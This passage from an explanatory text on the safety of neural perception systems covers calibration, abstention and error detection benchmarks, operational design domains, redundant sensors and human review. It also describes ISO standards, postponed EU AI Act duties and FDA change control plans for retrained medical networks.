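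Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone, and recommended adding simulations, staged scenarios and pilot studies. They expected some uncertainty to remain even with these methods. A simulator can test a system on a million virtual pedestrians overnight, but a run without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only in simulation. Simulated sensors may also work better than real ones, as in Volvo's reconstruction of the Tempe crash.

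### Confidence and abstention

The next step of the safety case is that the system can tell when its network is likely to be wrong. The simplest signal is the network's own confidence. A network is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at other levels. To check this, engineers sort labelled images into groups by confidence and compute

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of images in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

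In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident. They removed most of the calibration error by dividing all the class scores by one number, chosen using labelled images. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, dividing by 2 lowers the confidence in "cat" from 0.67 to 0.51. This correction may not work on images that differ from those used to choose the number. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration worsened as corruptions became stronger, even in networks corrected on clean images.

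A system can abstain when the network's confidence is below a threshold, and either pass the image to a person or switch to a safer mode. Coverage is the share of images on which the system does not abstain, and risk is the error rate on those images.

| Minimum confidence | Clear: answered | Clear: wrong | Clear: risk | Fog: answered | Fog: wrong | Fog: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
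| 0.6 | 900 | 54 | 6% | 800 | 264 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 700 | 14 | 2% | 500 | 100 | 20% |

On the clear images, a threshold of 0.9 cuts the risk from 10% to 2% but leaves 30% of the images for someone else to handle. In fog the network abstains more often, as it should, and the threshold still halves the risk, but the remaining risk is ten times what the developer measured on clear images. Detecting this increase requires labelled images from foggy days.

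### Confident errors

Abstention depends on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how often this is true in five networks. The AUC here is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell them apart. Their method, Canary, adds a second signal to the network's confidence.

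| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A, with Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.810 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.802 | 0.624 | 0.640 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.698 | 0.712 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 0.861 | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.680 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.878 | 0.822 | 0.684 | 0.687 |

Confidence remained a useful signal on ObjectNet's oddly placed household objects. On ImageNet-A, it was nearly useless for the ResNet-50 and weak for the other models. ImageNet-A was designed to be hard for a ResNet-50, but it still shows that ordinary, unedited photographs can cause errors that a confidence threshold won't catch.

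Convolution does not seem to be the cause, because ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had the best score of the five on ImageNet-A. Unlike the ResNet and EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and the two transformers were also pre-trained on a larger set of images. Higher accuracy does not guarantee that a model's confidence will be a better warning of errors. The EfficientNet was more accurate than the ResNet on ImageNet (82.7% against 80.4%), but its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

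Canary uses the list of numbers from which the network computes its class scores. Many changes to this list have almost no effect on the confidence. Canary removes the 512 directions in which the lists vary most, then measures how far the remainder is from those of training images in the predicted class. An image classified as a dog gets a lower combined score if its remainder is unlike those of the training images of dogs.

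Canary matched or improved on plain confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons, and takes about 50 microseconds per image on a GPU. But the gains are small. For the ResNet-50, the average AUC on shifted images rose from 0.839 to 0.840. Shin and Kim point out that Canary can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class.

### Unfamiliar images

Other methods try to detect images unlike anything in the training set, regardless of the network's confidence. Many use the same list of numbers and measure its distance from the nearest training images or from the average for each class. In Shin and Kim's tests, these methods were worse than plain confidence at finding errors. For ConvNeXt, averaged over all the shifted images, the AUC was 0.853 for plain confidence, 0.807 for distance to class averages and 0.525 for distance to the nearest training images. For ViT-B/16, the AUC was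 0.423 for distance to class averages and 0.494 for distance to the nearest training images. Both are below the 0.5 expected from chance, so the images the network got wrong tended to be slightly closer to the training data than the ones it got right.

This is partly because an image can be unfamiliar without being misclassified, and vice versa. A network may recognise a dog in an unusual photograph but confuse two breeds in an ordinary one. Shin and Kim did not test the detectors on the task they were designed for, which is flagging objects outside the network's classes, such as a wheelchair for an object detector trained on COCO.

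False alarms also limit how sensitive such a detector can be. If it flags 5% of normal frames at 30 frames per second, a car would get 90 false alarms a minute. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar objects. Tesla's visibility warnings, which often came too late in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, involve a similar trade-off.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

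A hospital might want to estimate a network's accuracy on its own scans without paying doctors to label them. One method chooses a confidence threshold so that, on familiar images, the share of predictions above it equals the network's accuracy. If the network is 90% accurate on those images and 90% of its predictions have confidence above 0.7, the method predicts 75% accuracy at a new hospital where 75% of predictions are above 0.7. Another method compares the predictions of different networks, on the theory that they disagree more where they are less accurate.

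*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. It measured how well each method's predictions ranked the models, using a correlation that equals 1 for a perfect ranking, and counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Test images | Confidence threshold | Agreement between networks | Effective methods, out of ten |
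|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Camera traps (WILDS) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods worked well on most artificial corruptions and on some new photographs, but failed on many of the shifts that matter most in medicine. On Camelyon17, the networks ranked highest by agreement tended to be the least accurate. Yu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts make networks overconfident, for example about blond men in CelebA. Even with a perfect ranking, the hospital would know only which network to choose, not whether it is good enough.

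No method can estimate a network's accuracy from unlabelled images under every shift without further assumptions. Two hospitals could have identical images but different correct labels, for example if they define a disease differently, and a method given only the images would predict the same accuracy for both. Labelling a random sample is more reliable. If a network gets 90 of 100 randomly chosen local scans right, its accuracy there is 90%, give or take about 6 points. Repeating the check every few months would reveal a large decline.

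### Restricting use and adding backups

The remaining steps of the safety case concern the rest of the system. A developer can restrict the system to an operational design domain, the stated conditions it is meant to work in. Suppose a car has one serious failure per million miles in clear weather and 100 per million in fog, and 2% of miles are foggy. Without a restriction, it has about 3 failures per million miles. If it detects fog nine times out of ten and doesn't drive when it does, the rate falls to 1.2. About a sixth of the remaining failures come from the 0.2% of miles where it drives in fog it failed to detect. The restriction fails when the system can't recognise that conditions have changed, or when they change faster than the car can stop or a driver can take over. It also doesn't protect against hazards inside the domain.

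A second type of sensor helps if its errors have different causes. If two sensors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But if 5% of one sensor's misses have a cause that also makes the other miss, such as slush covering both, both will miss at least one obstacle in 20,000. Training can also cause shared errors, because a camera network and a lidar network that learned from the same labels may both miss an object that the labellers left out.

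Tracking can bridge a few missed frames, but not a long run of them. It can also add delay. If software waits for an object to appear in five frames at ten frames per second, a car at 45 mph travels about 10 metres before the software reacts. A tracker also has to keep an object's history when the object's label changes, which Uber's tracker did not do.

Human review works only if the person sees the relevant image in time, can judge it independently and has the authority to act. A reviewer who receives only the images on which the network reports low confidence will miss the errors it makes with high confidence. The radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial had a better chance of catching such errors, since at least one of them read every mammogram. Drivers supervising an automated system face a harder task, because they may have to notice a rare mistake within seconds after hours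 in which nothing went wrong.

### Standards for cars

ISO, the international standards body, has published two documents that deal directly with imperfect networks in cars. One of them, ISO 21448 (2022), covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera network missing a pedestrian in glare. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software. Under ISO 21448, developers have to identify conditions that could trigger such errors, reduce the risk, test known dangerous scenarios, evaluate the chance of meeting unknown ones, and keep watching for new ones after release.

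ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components, covering safety requirements for the network, the choice and checking of training data, testing, monitoring in use, and the safety argument that combines them. Neither document sets a maximum miss rate or a minimum robust accuracy for all cars. The developer chooses the targets and has to justify them, so two companies could follow the same standard and accept different risks. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

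### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may use backups to achieve this. They must also have suitable protection against attacks, including adversarial examples. A certified radius might count as evidence of robustness, but the article sets no minimum radius or any other numerical threshold.

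These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that are meant to explain how to comply were late. The new dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with listed uses, such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure
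- 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices

Cars belong to a group of products that the Act mostly doesn't regulate directly. Instead, the EU intends to write matching requirements into the laws for each product. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into this group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add the high-risk requirements to the machinery rules.

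The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. Being a safety component is one of the main ways AI inside a product becomes high-risk. The component's intended purpose, as the provider defines it, must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A factory camera that stops a machine when a hand comes too close would count, unlike one that only checks for cosmetic defects.

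### Planned changes to medical devices

Old test results may not apply to a retrained network. The FDA's guidance on planned changes, finalised in December 2024, addresses this problem. A maker can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will carry out and test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application to release changes that stay within it.

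A plan might allow retraining for a new scanner, provided that the network still finds at least 90% of tumours in a fresh set of scans. The maker proposes this threshold and the FDA reviews it, since the guidance sets no general figure. The number of updates also matters. Suppose a test wrongly passes a substandard network 5% of the time. If a maker tries 20 substandard versions, each on new scans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.
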